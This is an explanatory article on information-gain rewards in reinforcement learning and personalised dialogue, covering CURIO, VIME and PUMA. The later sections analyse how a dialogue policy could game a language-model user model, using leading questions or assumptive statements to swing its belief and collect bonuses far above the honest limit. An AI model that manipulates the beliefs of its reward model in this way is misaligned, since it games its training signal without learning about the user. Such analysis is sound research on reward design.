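# Information-gain bonuses in reinforcement learning and how agents exploit them by manipulating inferred beliefs

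## Background: hidden user types, beliefs and rewards for learning

An information-gain bonus is an extra reward given to a learning agent when new evidence changes its estimate of something it cannot observe directly. In research on exploration, this is usually a fact about the environment, such as how a machine responds to its buttons. In recent work on conversational agents, it is a trait of the user, such as the kind of lesson a student finds easiest to follow. The bonus encourages the agent to ask questions before giving advice, but it can also encourage the agent to change its estimate by any method that works, including methods that reveal nothing about the user.

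### Learning from reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent picks an action at each step, the environment responds with an observation, and a reward function assigns the step a number. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the average total reward per episode. For a conversational agent, the actions are its messages, the observations are the user's replies, and an episode is one conversation.

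The sum that training tries to raise is the return. Designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, illustrates discounting with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, at which a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. Discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite when an interaction has no fixed end, and it favours policies that reach the goal sooner. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so the agent has no incentive to prepare for later rewards.

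The extrinsic reward is the reward for the task itself, while an intrinsic reward is for something else, such as visiting unfamiliar places or learning a fact.

### A student whose preference is hidden

In the simplest problems, the agent sees everything relevant to its next decision, as a chess program sees the whole board. When the agent sees only part of what is relevant, like a robot in a maze that sees only the corridor in front of it, the standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the environment has a state that changes in response to the agent's actions, and the agent's observations give only partial information about that state.

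*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) treats personalised conversation as a problem of this kind. The state consists of the transcript so far, which the agent can read, and the user type, which it cannot see. The type, which the paper assumes stays fixed throughout the conversation, affects how the user replies and how well a given response suits that user. The training method, CURIO, rewards a language model at each turn for improving an estimate of the type.

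A tutor has one student, who prefers either stories or hands-on work. The tutor's belief is a probability distribution over these two user types, starting at 50% on each. The tutor asks whether the student would rather hear how somebody discovered an idea or try it out. Students of both types give the answer that fits their type 90% of the time. This student asks for the story.

Bayes' rule gives the new belief. The tutor multiplies the old probability of each type by the probability that a student of that type would have given this answer, then rescales so that the results sum to 1:

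new(u) ∝ P(answer | question, u) × old(u)

For stories the product is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and for hands-on work it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing each by their sum, 0.50, gives a belief of 90% stories and 10% hands-on. If the tutor had instead asked whether the student was ready to begin, which both types answer the same way, the two products would have been equal and the belief would have stayed at 50% for each type.

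Murphy explains that if the agent knows how the environment works, an optimal policy can act on the belief alone and ignore the rest of the history. However, computing the belief exactly is intractable for realistic POMDPs, and in open conversation nobody knows how likely each type of student is to produce each possible sentence. Wan and colleagues therefore replace Bayes' rule with a user model, a trained or prompted language model that reads the transcript and outputs a probability for each type. These probabilities are not guaranteed to change as Bayes' rule would require.

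### Entropy and KL divergence

Information theory offers two ways to put a number on what the student's answer did to the belief. The first is the fall in entropy, where entropy measures how spread out a belief is:

H(b) = −Σ b(u) ln b(u)

The sum runs over the user types. Entropy is zero when the tutor is certain and highest when every type is equally likely. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. The tutor's entropy starts at ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and falls by 0.368 to 0.325 nats after the answer.

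The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares the two beliefs directly:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(u) ln [new(u) / old(u)]

For the tutor this is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.529 − 0.161, which is again 0.368 nats. KL divergence is zero when the two beliefs are equal and positive otherwise. It depends on the order of the beliefs, so swapping them here would give 0.511 nats.

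The two measures agree on the first answer only because the tutor started by giving each type equal probability. Suppose the tutor then asks a second question that is equally reliable and has independent errors.

| Student's answer | Belief in "stories" | Fall in entropy (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer: stories | 50% → 90% | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Second answer: stories again | 90% → 98.8% | 0.259 | 0.066 |
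| Second answer: hands-on instead | 90% → 50% | −0.368 | 0.511 |

A contradictory second answer leaves the tutor exactly as uncertain as it was at the start. The entropy column shows this as a loss, but the KL column shows the largest gain in the table, because KL divergence measures how far the belief moved, whether or not the tutor became more certain.

The fall in entropy and the KL divergence can differ for a single answer, but they are equal when averaged over the answers the tutor's own model predicts. A tutor that is 90% sure of "stories" should expect a confirming answer 82% of the time and a contradicting one 18% of the time. Weighted by those probabilities, both measures average 0.146 nats. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) states that, in general, both averages equal the mutual information between the answer and the hidden quantity,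 which is how much one can be expected to reveal about the other. If contradictions turn up more than 18% of the time, the two averages are no longer equal.

### Why designers pay for learning

A tutor with a perfect policy would ask its question even without a bonus. Suppose the extrinsic reward at the end of the conversation is 1 if the lesson suited the student and 0 if it did not. Guessing earns 0.5 on average, while asking first and following the answer earns 0.9. If the question delays the lesson by a turn, discounting at γ = 0.99 reduces the 0.9 only to 0.891. But the agent has to discover the benefit of asking by trial, which is difficult.

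Suppose the tutor sends ten messages, one of which is the useful question. The tutor receives a single reward at the end, and the learning algorithm has to divide the credit among all ten messages. In a successful conversation, the greeting and the closing joke get about as much credit as the question. One conversation is also weak evidence of the question's value, since half of the conversations without it succeed by luck and a tenth of those with it fail. The algorithm can detect the advantage of asking only over many conversations, and only if the untrained tutor asks such questions often enough to allow a comparison.

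Wan and colleagues say this sparse reward is one reason it is hard to produce personalised conversation with standard training. Another reason they give is uneven data. When most users belong to one group, a policy that suits the majority already scores well, and training tends to settle on that policy. If 80% of students preferred stories, a tutor that told everyone a story would earn 0.8, and asking the question would add only 0.1.

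An intrinsic reward shortens the search. If a tutor receives the KL divergence as a bonus, it gets 0.368 on the turn when the student answers and nothing for the greeting, so it can immediately tell which message was useful. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, recommends such rewards especially for environments where extrinsic rewards are sparse or missing.

The drawback is that the designer now rewards a stand-in for the real goal. This can lead to reward hacking, in which the agent obtains high reward through behaviour the designer did not want. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

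The table above shows this for the tutor, which earns 0.511 nats when its belief swings from 90% back to 50%, more than it earned from the first honest answer. If the student answers truthfully and the tutor updates by Bayes' rule, such swings happen only occasionally, by chance, and the total bonus cannot on average exceed the tutor's initial uncertainty of 0.693 nats. But a tutor that could cause these swings, by wording its questions so that the student seems to contradict earlier answers, would collect the bonus each time without learning more about the student.

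### From informative experiments to curious agents

Before the measure was used as a reward, the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956 as a way to score an experiment by the information it provides, building on Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The experimenter specifies a prior distribution over the unknown quantity, and the score is how much the experiment is expected to reduce entropy. Lindley intended it for experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. José Bernardo justified the measure in terms of decisions in 1979, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) recounts.

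Lindley's score lets the tutor choose between questions before asking either. The question about discovery stories draws a fitting answer 90% of the time and has an expected gain of 0.368 nats. A vaguer question that draws a fitting answer only 60% of the time has an expected gain of 0.020 nats, about one eighteenth as much. These gains are only as accurate as the 90% and 60% estimates used to calculate them. Rainforth and colleagues argue that Bayesian experimental design in general works only as well as the experimenter's model matches the process that produces the data.

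*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) defines curiosity as the desire to improve a world model, a component that predicts how the environment will react. An earlier design of Schmidhuber's rewarded the agent whenever the world model's prediction was wrong, with the expectation that the errors would shrink as the model learned and the agent would then move on. This fails in an environment with real randomness, because the errors at an unpredictable spot never shrink and the agent keeps collecting reward there without learning anything. Schmidhuber instead rewarded the agent for the change in the model's estimated reliability, so the reward stops at a spot where the model can no longer improve. In a test world of 100 states, partly random and partly predictable, the error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

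In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) have since proved a precise version of the criticism of prediction error. Their example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup, the agent can choose an inspection mode, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, or a play mode, which keeps a display of partly random digits and colours running. If the agent is rewarded for observations that are hard to predict, every optimal policy skips the inspection. A reward equal to the KL divergence between the agent's successive beliefs favours inspection for any discount factor below 1.

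In *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995) combined Schmidhuber's 1991 work with the theory of experimental design and used information gain itself as the reward. Their agent estimated the probability of each outcome of each action by counting, and its reward at each step was how much the latest observation changed those estimates. They proposed measuring the change by the sum of the absolute differences in probability, the difference in entropy, or the KL divergence.

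In the larger test world, 99 of the 100 states behaved predictably and one sent the agent to a random state whatever it did, so nearly everything worth learning was about that one state. The agent rewarded for entropy changes learned to go straight there. Its model took about 26 million steps to reach 459 of the true environment's 460.5 nats of entropy, while random search needed 1.6 billion. In a ten-state version, however, the curious agents' estimates were still far worse than those of random search after 1,024 steps, because the agents had not yet found out where there was something to learn. The outcome probabilities in both worlds stayed the same whatever the agent did, and the estimates came from plain counts, so the agent could earn the reward only by gathering data.

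For beliefs about a hidden fact, the choice of measure can matter a good deal, although Storck and colleagues expected it to make little difference among their three because all three shrink at the same rate as observations accumulate. Viteri and colleagues compare two policies in an environment with four unknown bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. One policy learns all four bits at once, while the other learns three of them one at a time and never learns the fourth. Measured by absolute differences in probability, each bit learned separately moves the belief by 1, for a total of 3, but learning all four at once moves it by only 1.875. An agent rewarded by this measure therefore does better by learning less in more steps. With KL divergence, the reward is 4 bits for learning the complete answer and 3 for the partial one.

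## How the bonus is computed in exploration and in dialogue

The curious agents of the 1990s kept a table of counts, with an entry for every outcome of every action. Such a table would be too large for a walking robot. In one standard simulation, the robot's state and action are described by 26 numbers, and even rounding each number to one of ten values would require 10²⁶ entries. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) replaced the table with a neural network, which made the information-gain bonus usable for continuous movement.

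### A belief over models of the environment

VIME, short for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. An ordinary network has a single value for each of its weights. VIME's network has a Gaussian distribution for each weight, which is wide if the data say little about that weight and narrow if they say a lot. Together the distributions form a belief over many possible models of the environment. Each observation changes the belief, and the agent receives the size of the change on top of its extrinsic reward r:

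r′ = r + η · KL(new belief ‖ old belief)

The designer chooses η, which sets how much the agent values exploring compared with doing the task.

The hard part is finding the new belief. Bayes' rule would require an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which nobody can compute for a large network. VIME uses variational inference instead: it restricts the belief to a simple family of distributions, here independent Gaussians, and searches that family for the member q closest to the exact answer. The search maximises a quantity called the variational lower bound:

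L = E_q[ln p(data | weights)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term rises when networks drawn from q predict the data well, and the second lowers L as q moves away from the prior. L equals the log probability of the data minus the KL divergence from q to the true posterior. The log probability does not depend on q, so raising L brings q closer to the posterior, even though the posterior is unknown.

Gaussians also make the bonus easy to calculate. If a weight's standard deviation stays at σ while its mean moves by d, the weight contributes d²/(2σ²) to the KL divergence. A shift of 0.1 contributes 0.005 nats when σ is 1 and 0.5 nats when σ is 0.1, because the same shift is larger relative to the agent's uncertainty about the weight. Narrowing the distribution also adds to the bonus. If the mean stays the same and σ falls from 1 to 0.5, the weight contributes 0.318 nats.

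In practice, Houthooft and colleagues reward an observation according to how far one update on that observation alone would move the current belief. They train the network separately, at intervals, on random samples of stored experience. They also divide each KL divergence by the median value from recent trajectories. They reason that the variance of the KL divergence goes to zero once the network has learned the environment, so comparing observations with one another has the same effect as using the raw values. But dividing by a small median magnifies whatever differences remain, and the sum of the rescaled bonuses no longer measures how much the agent has learned.

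Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on simulated control tasks with very sparse rewards. In one, a car in a valley earned a reward of 1 only when it escaped up the right-hand slope. In another, a simulated cheetah earned nothing until it had moved forward more than five units. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal in these tasks, and VIME did significantly better.

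How much the bonus helps depends on the quality of the belief used to compute it. *Noisy Natural Gradient as Variational Inference* (2017) reports an experiment that kept VIME's reward and policy training method but used a better approximation to the posterior. Exploration became considerably more efficient on all three tasks tested.

### The noisy television

Rewarding an agent for its prediction errors is simpler, because it requires no distribution over models. Schmidhuber had already found that such an agent gets stuck wherever the environment is random. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of moving leaves. A model that predicts every pixel will keep making errors about the leaves, so the agent will keep earning reward for watching them even though they are irrelevant to what it does. The paper proposes predicting only features of the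 scene that the agent can affect or that can affect the agent.

This trap is known as the noisy-TV problem. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) turned this thought experiment into a real one by placing a television in a virtual maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the maze's reward consistently after enough training. The filtered features gave little protection because the agent controlled the noise. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) compares this set-up to handing the agent a remote control.

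An information-gain bonus should avoid the trap, because unpredictable noise soon stops changing the agent's beliefs much. Suppose the television shows either heads or tails at random, and the agent begins with a uniform belief over how often heads comes up. The first result moves that belief by 0.193 nats. After 49 heads and 49 tails, the next result moves it by only 0.005 nats, even though it is just as unpredictable as the first. A reward equal to the agent's surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the result, would be 0.693 nats for both flips and for every flip in between that came when heads and tails were tied.

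*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) compares rewards for prediction error with rewards for improvement in a grid of 900 cells. Each cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. The pattern is fixed in half of the cells and randomly changes on every visit in the other half. After 35,000 steps, the agent rewarded for prediction error had an average error of 7.11 on the fixed patterns. Predicting a value halfway between black and white for every pixel would give an error of 7.07, so this agent had learned essentially nothing. With Schmidhuber's 1991 reward for improvement, the error was 2.94. Both results are averages over five runs, and the gap between them is far larger than the variation between runs.

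Neither result shows that an information-gain bonus is safe with a poor learner. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* notes that a weak learning algorithm, an overly simple model or hidden information can make an environment unpredictable to the agent even if nothing in it is random. The KL bonus has a similar weakness. It fades in front of the television only because the agent's belief settles under Bayes' rule. If the belief kept changing with every flip, the agent would have as much reason to keep watching as an agent rewarded for its prediction errors.

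### From a maze to a conversation

CURIO transfers the bonus from a belief about the environment to a belief about the user. Training involves four language models: the policy, a simulated user, a user model and a reward model. One conversation proceeds as follows:

1. The policy, which is the only one of the four that the reward is meant to improve, writes a message.
2. The simulated user, a fixed model with an assigned user type, replies.
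3. The user model reads the transcript, including the new reply, and outputs a probability for each user type. Wan and colleagues use a prompted Gemma 7B, a small open-weight model from Google.
4. A formula compares the new belief with the old one, or scores the new belief by itself, to produce an intrinsic reward for the policy's message.
5. After the final turn, the reward model reads the whole conversation and produces the extrinsic reward.

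The user model replaces Bayes' rule, so this procedure doesn't check that the new belief follows from the old one and the student's reply. The user model's input also includes the tutor's messages, so the tutor's wording can influence the belief.

The reward on turn t combines three parts:

R(t) = R_ext(t) + λ · R_int(t) − β · KL(policy ‖ original model)

The agent receives R_int on every turn, but R_ext is zero until the last turn. The weight λ sets the importance of learning about the user. If a suitable lesson earns a reward of 1 and λ is also 1, a single shift in the belief from 90% back to 50%, worth 0.511 nats, adds a bonus of more than half the reward for the entire task. At λ = 0.1, the same shift adds about a twentieth of the task reward.

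The last part of the formula also uses KL divergence, but here it compares how likely the trained policy and the original model are to write the same words, and doesn't involve user types. If the policy writes a word that it gives a probability of 20% and the original model gives 10%, the word adds ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, to the penalty before weighting by β. The penalty discourages the policy from drifting into strange text that happens to score well. It is much less effective against a fluent, ordinary sentence that leads the user model to a false conclusion, because the original model might well have written it too.

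The user model is needed only during training, because its belief is used only to compute the reward and the policy learns to ask and adapt from the transcript alone. The reward can therefore also use information that would be unavailable with a real user. Each simulated user has an assigned type, so the reward can depend on whether the belief has moved towards the correct type.

### Six rewards for one reply

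Wan and colleagues compare six formulas. In the table below, b is the old belief, b′ the new one, u* the true user type, H entropy and γ the discount factor. The student's true preference is for stories, and the percentages show the user model's belief in stories before and after a turn. The values use natural logarithms and γ = 1.

| Reward | Formula | Fitting answer: 50% → 90% | Unusual answer: 50% → 10% | Small talk: 90% → 90% | Contradiction: 90% → 50% |
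|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAcc | γb′(u*) − b(u*) | 0.400 | −0.400 | 0 | −0.400 |
| DiffLogAcc | γ ln b′(u*) − ln b(u*) | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0 | −0.588 |
| DiffEnt | H(b) − γH(b′) | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 | −0.368 |
| Acc | b′(u*) | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Ent | −H(b′) | −0.325 | −0.325 | −0.325 | −0.693 |
| InfoGain | KL(b′ ‖ b) | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.511 |

The table gives Acc and Ent without a constant offset. Adding a constant to either would change every turn's reward by the same amount, which makes no difference to the policy if all conversations have the same length. If the policy can end a conversation early, the offset matters because rewards that are always positive favour long conversations and rewards that are always negative favour short ones.

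DiffAcc, DiffLogAcc and Acc are grounded rewards, meaning that they use the student's true type. One story-lover in ten will give the answer typical of a hands-on learner, and the user model's belief that the student is a story-lover will then fall to 10%. The grounded rewards score this turn low. DiffEnt, Ent and InfoGain give the same reward as if the belief had risen to 90%, because the user model has become equally certain and its belief has moved equally far.

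The logarithm in DiffLogAcc penalizes confident mistakes heavily. When the belief in the true type falls from 50% to 10%, DiffLogAcc subtracts 1.609, while DiffAcc subtracts 0.4. The logarithm also gives more credit for early progress on an unlikely type. If the belief in a user's true type rises from 1% to 2%, DiffLogAcc adds 0.693 and DiffAcc adds 0.01.

Acc and Ent reward the state of the belief, not the change in it, so a tutor that asks a good question keeps earning reward for it during later small talk. This favours asking early. In a ten-turn conversation, a tutor that raises the belief from 50% to 90% on the first turn and keeps it there earns a total of 9 from Acc, while one that waits until the tenth turn earns 5.4. With γ = 1, DiffAcc gives both tutors 0.4. The three "Diff" rewards have the form of potential-based shaping, and a theorem guarantees that such bonuses leave the best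 policy unchanged under certain conditions.

"Information gain" can refer to either DiffEnt or InfoGain. Houthooft and colleagues first propose that a curious agent should maximise the fall in entropy, then use the KL divergence as the reward because the two have the same average. DiffLogAcc also has this average for the tutor's first question, where nine fitting answers at 0.588 and one unusual answer at −1.609 have a mean of 0.368.

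The two measures agree on average only when the agent's predictions are correct, but Houthooft and colleagues write the average in terms of the environment's true behaviour. Suppose that a tutor with a 90% belief in stories gets answers that contradict it half of the time instead of the expected 18%, either because the belief was wrong or because the tutor words its questions to invite such answers. The KL divergence then averages 0.289 nats per answer, about twice the 0.146 nats that the tutor expected, while entropy rises by an average of 0.054 nats. A tutor rewarded with InfoGain would learn to ask more questions of this kind, and one rewarded with DiffEnt would learn to stop.

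The choice between the two formulas hardly matters in VIME's setting, where a single observation moves the belief only slightly. Houthooft and colleagues reversed the order of the beliefs in the KL divergence and noticed no significant difference, which they attribute to the two versions being nearly equal for small changes. In dialogue, a single sentence from a student can change a belief from 50% to 90%, and the order matters for a change that large. Findings about which formula works in robot control are therefore weak evidence about which one works in dialogue.

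### Recommending exercise to a thousand simulated users

Wan and colleagues designed a task, Exercise Recommendation, in which success depends entirely on learning about the user. The agent plays a health adviser that talks with a user over several turns and then recommends one of eight exercise strategies. Each of the 1,000 simulated users has 20 attributes, but only five determine which strategy is right, so an adviser that picked topics at random would ask three quarters of its questions about irrelevant ones. The extrinsic reward depends only on whether the final recommendation matches the strategy assigned to that user's profile.

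A random guess would be right 12.5% of the time. Before reinforcement learning, the model had learned from example conversations and recommended the right strategy to 54% of users. Standard multi-turn reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains on the reward given at the end of the conversation, raised this to 68.5%. The best version of CURIO, which adds an intrinsic reward, reached 87.5%.

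Wan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how the agents handled unfamiliar users. The standard method did much worse on new users than on those from training, and they suspect that it had memorised links between superficial details and particular strategies. The CURIO agents learned to ask questions whose answers distinguished between user types, which also works with new users. This fits how the bonus works. A question about an irrelevant attribute should leave the user model's belief unchanged and so earn nothing from a reward for change, while a question about one of the five relevant attributes earns a reward as soon as the user answers.

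Exercise Recommendation is a favourable setting for such a bonus because each user has a correct strategy, and the extrinsic reward depends on whether the recommendation matches it. An agent that steered the user model towards a convenient but false belief could still collect an ungrounded bonus, but it would lose the task reward if it acted on that belief. Wan and colleagues' other task, in which a tutor teaches simulated students, lacks this check because its extrinsic reward does not depend on the student's type. The 87.5% is also the best result among several reward formulas, so a designer who picked one in advance might not reach it.

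### Choosing a question by its expected effect

More recent dialogue systems use the same quantities in other ways. *InfoPO* again trains the agent with a reward for useful information, but *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces PUMA, which does not train the agent. PUMA uses fixed language models, prompted for different jobs, to estimate what each possible action would reveal before choosing one.

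PUMA also drops CURIO's assumption that the hidden trait stays fixed. Its target is the user's current state, such as how ready a person is to change a habit, and this state can change in response to what the system says. One component maintains a belief over the state. Another, the world model, predicts how the state will change after each action and what the user will say next. PUMA then picks the action a with the lowest score:

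G(a) = E[H(belief about the next state)] + E[−ln p_pref(next reply)]

The first term is the uncertainty that PUMA expects to remain after the user replies. The second is low when the predicted reply is one the designer wants, because p_pref gives those replies higher probabilities. The formula comes from active inference, a neuroscience theory that treats both learning and pursuing goals as ways of reducing one quantity, expected free energy.

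The balance between the terms can shift during a conversation, as it does for the tutor, which chooses the action with the lower total. In this example, the student's preference is fixed, and p_pref gives 0.5 to the reply the tutor expects if it starts the lesson and 0.4 to any reply to a question. At the beginning, asking leaves an expected entropy of 0.325 nats and has a preference term of 0.916, for a total of 1.241. Starting the lesson leaves the entropy at 0.693 nats and has a preference term of 0.693, for a total of 1.386, so the tutor asks. Once the belief has reached 90%, the total is 1.095 for another question and 1.018 for starting the lesson, so the tutor starts the lesson.

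This differs from a bonus in timing. CURIO's policy receives a reward after a reply has changed the belief, and over many conversations it can discover any kind of message that reliably does so. PUMA compares predictions within the current conversation and does not adjust its language models to raise a reward. It can still choose badly if its world model misjudges how a user will react. Its formula also does not distinguish between revealing the user's state and changing it. An action that pushes every user into the same state would leave little uncertainty about the next state, even if PUMA had learned nothing about the previous one.

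Luo and colleagues tested PUMA on motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people find their own reasons to change. The simulated clients came from 38 profiles with annotated counselling sessions, and the main test used clients who were not yet considering change at the start. Built on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, PUMA brought 75.9% of these clients to the stage of preparing to act, in an average of 12.2 turns. The best other counselling system reached 52% in 13.1 turns. With Llama-3.1-8B, PUMA brought 83% of clients to that stage, compared with 59% for the best other system.

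PUMA estimated the client's state only modestly better than a simpler method did. It identified the current stage correctly 68.9% of the time, compared with 66.7% for a single model with a long prompt. A language model that judged the quality of the counselling gave PUMA 4.37 on average and human counsellors 3.85, so the judge's scores are hard to accept as a measure of good counselling. Luo and colleagues provide better evidence that the selection rule helps. When they switched it off and kept the belief and the world model, the share of clients who reached the preparation stage fell from 75.9% to 62.1%. But switching off the rule removes both the uncertainty term and the preference term, so the drop could come from losing either one.

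## Why honest learning limits the bonus and a movable belief does not

On average, a tutor that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule cannot earn more in information-gain bonuses than its initial uncertainty. A short proof shows which assumptions this limit requires.

### The limit and its proof

Let b be the tutor's belief before a question and b′ its belief after the answer. The tutor's model gives each answer o a probability P(o), and Bayes' rule sets b′(u) = b(u) P(o | u) / P(o). Averaging the new belief over all the answers the tutor might get returns the old belief:

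Σ P(o) b′(u) = Σ b(u) P(o | u) = b(u)

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Its expected next value always equals its present value. A tutor that is 90% sure of "stories" expects an 82% chance of rising to 98.8% and an 18% chance of falling to 50%, which averages to 90%. If the average were higher, the tutor would already have a reason to be more confident.

The bonus for one answer is the difference between two sums over the user types:

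KL(b′ ‖ b) = Σ b′(u) ln b′(u) − Σ b′(u) ln b(u)

The sum with ln b′(u) is −H(b′), the negative entropy of the new belief. In the sum with ln b(u), the logarithm does not depend on the answer, so averaging over answers turns b′(u) into b(u) and leaves −H(b). The expected bonus is therefore the expected fall in entropy, which is also the mutual information between the answer and the user type:

E[KL(b′ ‖ b)] = H(b) − E[H(b′)]

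Over a conversation of T turns, the entropy left after one answer is the starting entropy for the next question. The intermediate terms cancel:

E[total bonus] = H(b₀) − E[H(b_T)] ≤ H(b₀)

The limit still holds if the tutor chooses each question based on earlier answers, because the equation for one turn holds after every possible history. The limit is ln 2 (0.693 nats) for two equally likely types. It would be ln 8 (2.079 nats) for the eight strategies in Wan and colleagues' exercise task if all eight were equally likely at the start.

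If the tutor keeps repeating its 90% reliable question and the errors are independent, the bonus shrinks quickly. It is 0.368 nats for the first answer, then averages 0.146 for the second and 0.083 for the third. The average total after three answers is 0.598 nats, and all further repetitions together can add no more than 0.095 to it.

Individual conversations can exceed the limit. Suppose the tutor starts out believing that 80% of students prefer stories, which gives an entropy of 0.500 nats. Learning for certain that a student prefers stories earns 0.223 nats, while learning that a student prefers hands-on work earns 1.609. The average, weighted by 80% and 20%, is 0.500 nats, the same as the starting entropy.

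The average bonus depends on how the student types are weighted. If half of the students actually prefer hands-on work, the same honest tutor averages 0.916 nats, because the answers no longer occur as often as its model predicts. This excess is harmless, since the tutor really has learned each student's type and can collect no further bonus.

### What an honest informer gains from timing

Under the same assumptions, the expected total is the same whether the tutor learns everything in one turn or a little in each. Many other measures of belief change lack this property.

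Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news to someone facing some decision. They prove that every valid measure has a matching measure of uncertainty, and that the expected information equals the expected fall in that uncertainty. For KL divergence, the matching measure is entropy; for the squared change in a belief, it is variance. No distance metric between beliefs is valid, including Euclidean distance. They also show that valid measures are the only reward schemes that never give an informant a reason to withhold information. If the designer discounts later rewards, a tutor rewarded by KL divergence has a reason to learn early.

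The economics paper *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) works out how much an informer can gain by choosing when to reveal information if the reward is not a valid measure. The informer, who might be a mystery writer or the organiser of a sports league, decides how much to reveal in each period, and the audience updates by Bayes' rule. In the paper's main model of surprise, the audience's enjoyment in each period is the distance its belief moves in that period.

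The table shows three of their schedules applied to a belief that starts at 50%. Each schedule reveals the truth by the end and maximizes surprise for its number of steps.

| Schedule | Expected total distance | Expected total of squared changes | Expected total KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the truth at once | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| Move to 25% or 75%, then reveal | 0.625 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
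| Move to 25% or 75%, then either reveal or return to 50%, then reveal anything still hidden | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.693 |

The largest possible total distance grows with the number of steps, T. For large T it is roughly 0.4√T, or about 4 for 100 steps. An honest agent rewarded for distance would therefore do well to release its information in small instalments that move the belief back and forth. The total of the squared changes, which Ely and colleagues call a "budget of variance", is the same under any schedule that ends in certainty. Ely told Dubner in *How to Create Suspense* that the entertainer's task is to economise on a scarce resource, the ability to change someone's beliefs.

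Timing also matters if the audience gets diminishing returns from large changes in belief, as in Ely and colleagues' model of suspense. The informer then does best to spread the expected squared change evenly over the periods. A designer could accidentally create the same incentive by capping the bonus. Suppose the bonus is KL divergence, capped at 0.2 nats per turn to keep extreme rewards out of training. The tutor then gets only 0.2 nats for its clear question, and could get more by splitting it into several vague ones.

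The three-step schedule also shows why honesty needs enforcing. An informer who could choose would always return the belief from 75% or 25% to 50% before moving it to certainty, because that path gives a larger total bonus. Under the schedule, the belief takes that path only half of the time, for a total of 0.968 nats, and otherwise goes straight to certainty, for a total of 0.418 nats.

Ely and colleagues call this a commitment problem. A mystery writer may want to build a case against the butler and then reveal in the last chapter that the maid did it. But rational readers who expect such tricks will ignore the early clues, so their beliefs will not move until the end and the writer will stay within the budget.

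CURIO's user model is a fixed language model. It does not learn to discount detours as the policy learns to produce them, so it does not limit the bonus in this way.

### What a swinging belief earns

If the user model's belief in stories falls from 90% to 10% in one turn, the KL divergence is 0.8 × ln 9, or 1.758 nats, which is two and a half times the limit for an entire honest conversation. If the belief moves from 50% to 90% on the first turn and then swings between 90% and 10% for nine more turns, the total is 0.368 + 9 × 1.758, or about 16.2 nats, even though the user model ends exactly as certain as it was after the first turn.

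The bonus for reversing a user model's belief has no upper limit. Each swing between 99% and 1% earns 4.503 nats, and the bonus grows as the model becomes more confident in the belief being reversed.

A Bayesian reasoner could make one of these swings, but not reliably. Since the expected next belief must be 90%, the chance of falling to 10% is at most one in nine. The chance of nine such swings in a row is at most one in 9⁹, or about one in 387 million. An agent that produces them in conversation after conversation must be breaking at least one of the proof's assumptions.

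Wan and colleagues describe InfoGain as the mutual information between the user's type and the next state of the conversation, but this is true on average only under the proof's assumptions. One assumption is that the belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. CURIO's procedure does not ensure that the user model's outputs meet this condition.

Even small swings in the belief can push the bonus past the limit. If the belief moves back and forth between 80% and 90% because the user model is sensitive to wording, each round trip adds 0.081 nats. Nine round trips add 0.730 nats, more than the limit for two equally likely types.

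The proof also assumes that only the student's answers are evidence of the student's type. Suppose the tutor writes, "Since you enjoy hands-on work, let's build a circuit." Given the same transcript so far, a tutor that does not know the student's type is equally likely to write this to either type of student. The probabilities therefore cancel under Bayes' rule, and the belief does not change until the student replies. But a language model asked to guess the student's preference from the transcript may treat the sentence as evidence that the student enjoys hands-on work, which would let the tutor change the belief without any answer from the student.

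Even a user model that applies Bayes' rule correctly can give too large a bonus if the agent influences the answers in a way the model does not account for. Suppose the tutor asks, "You'd rather try it yourself, wouldn't you?", and 95% of hands-on students and 85% of story-lovers agree. The answer reveals little about the student, and its expected information gain is only 0.014 nats. But if the user model treats the reply as 90% reliable, a "yes" raises its probability that the student is hands-on from 50% to 90% and earns the agent a bonus of 0.368 nats.

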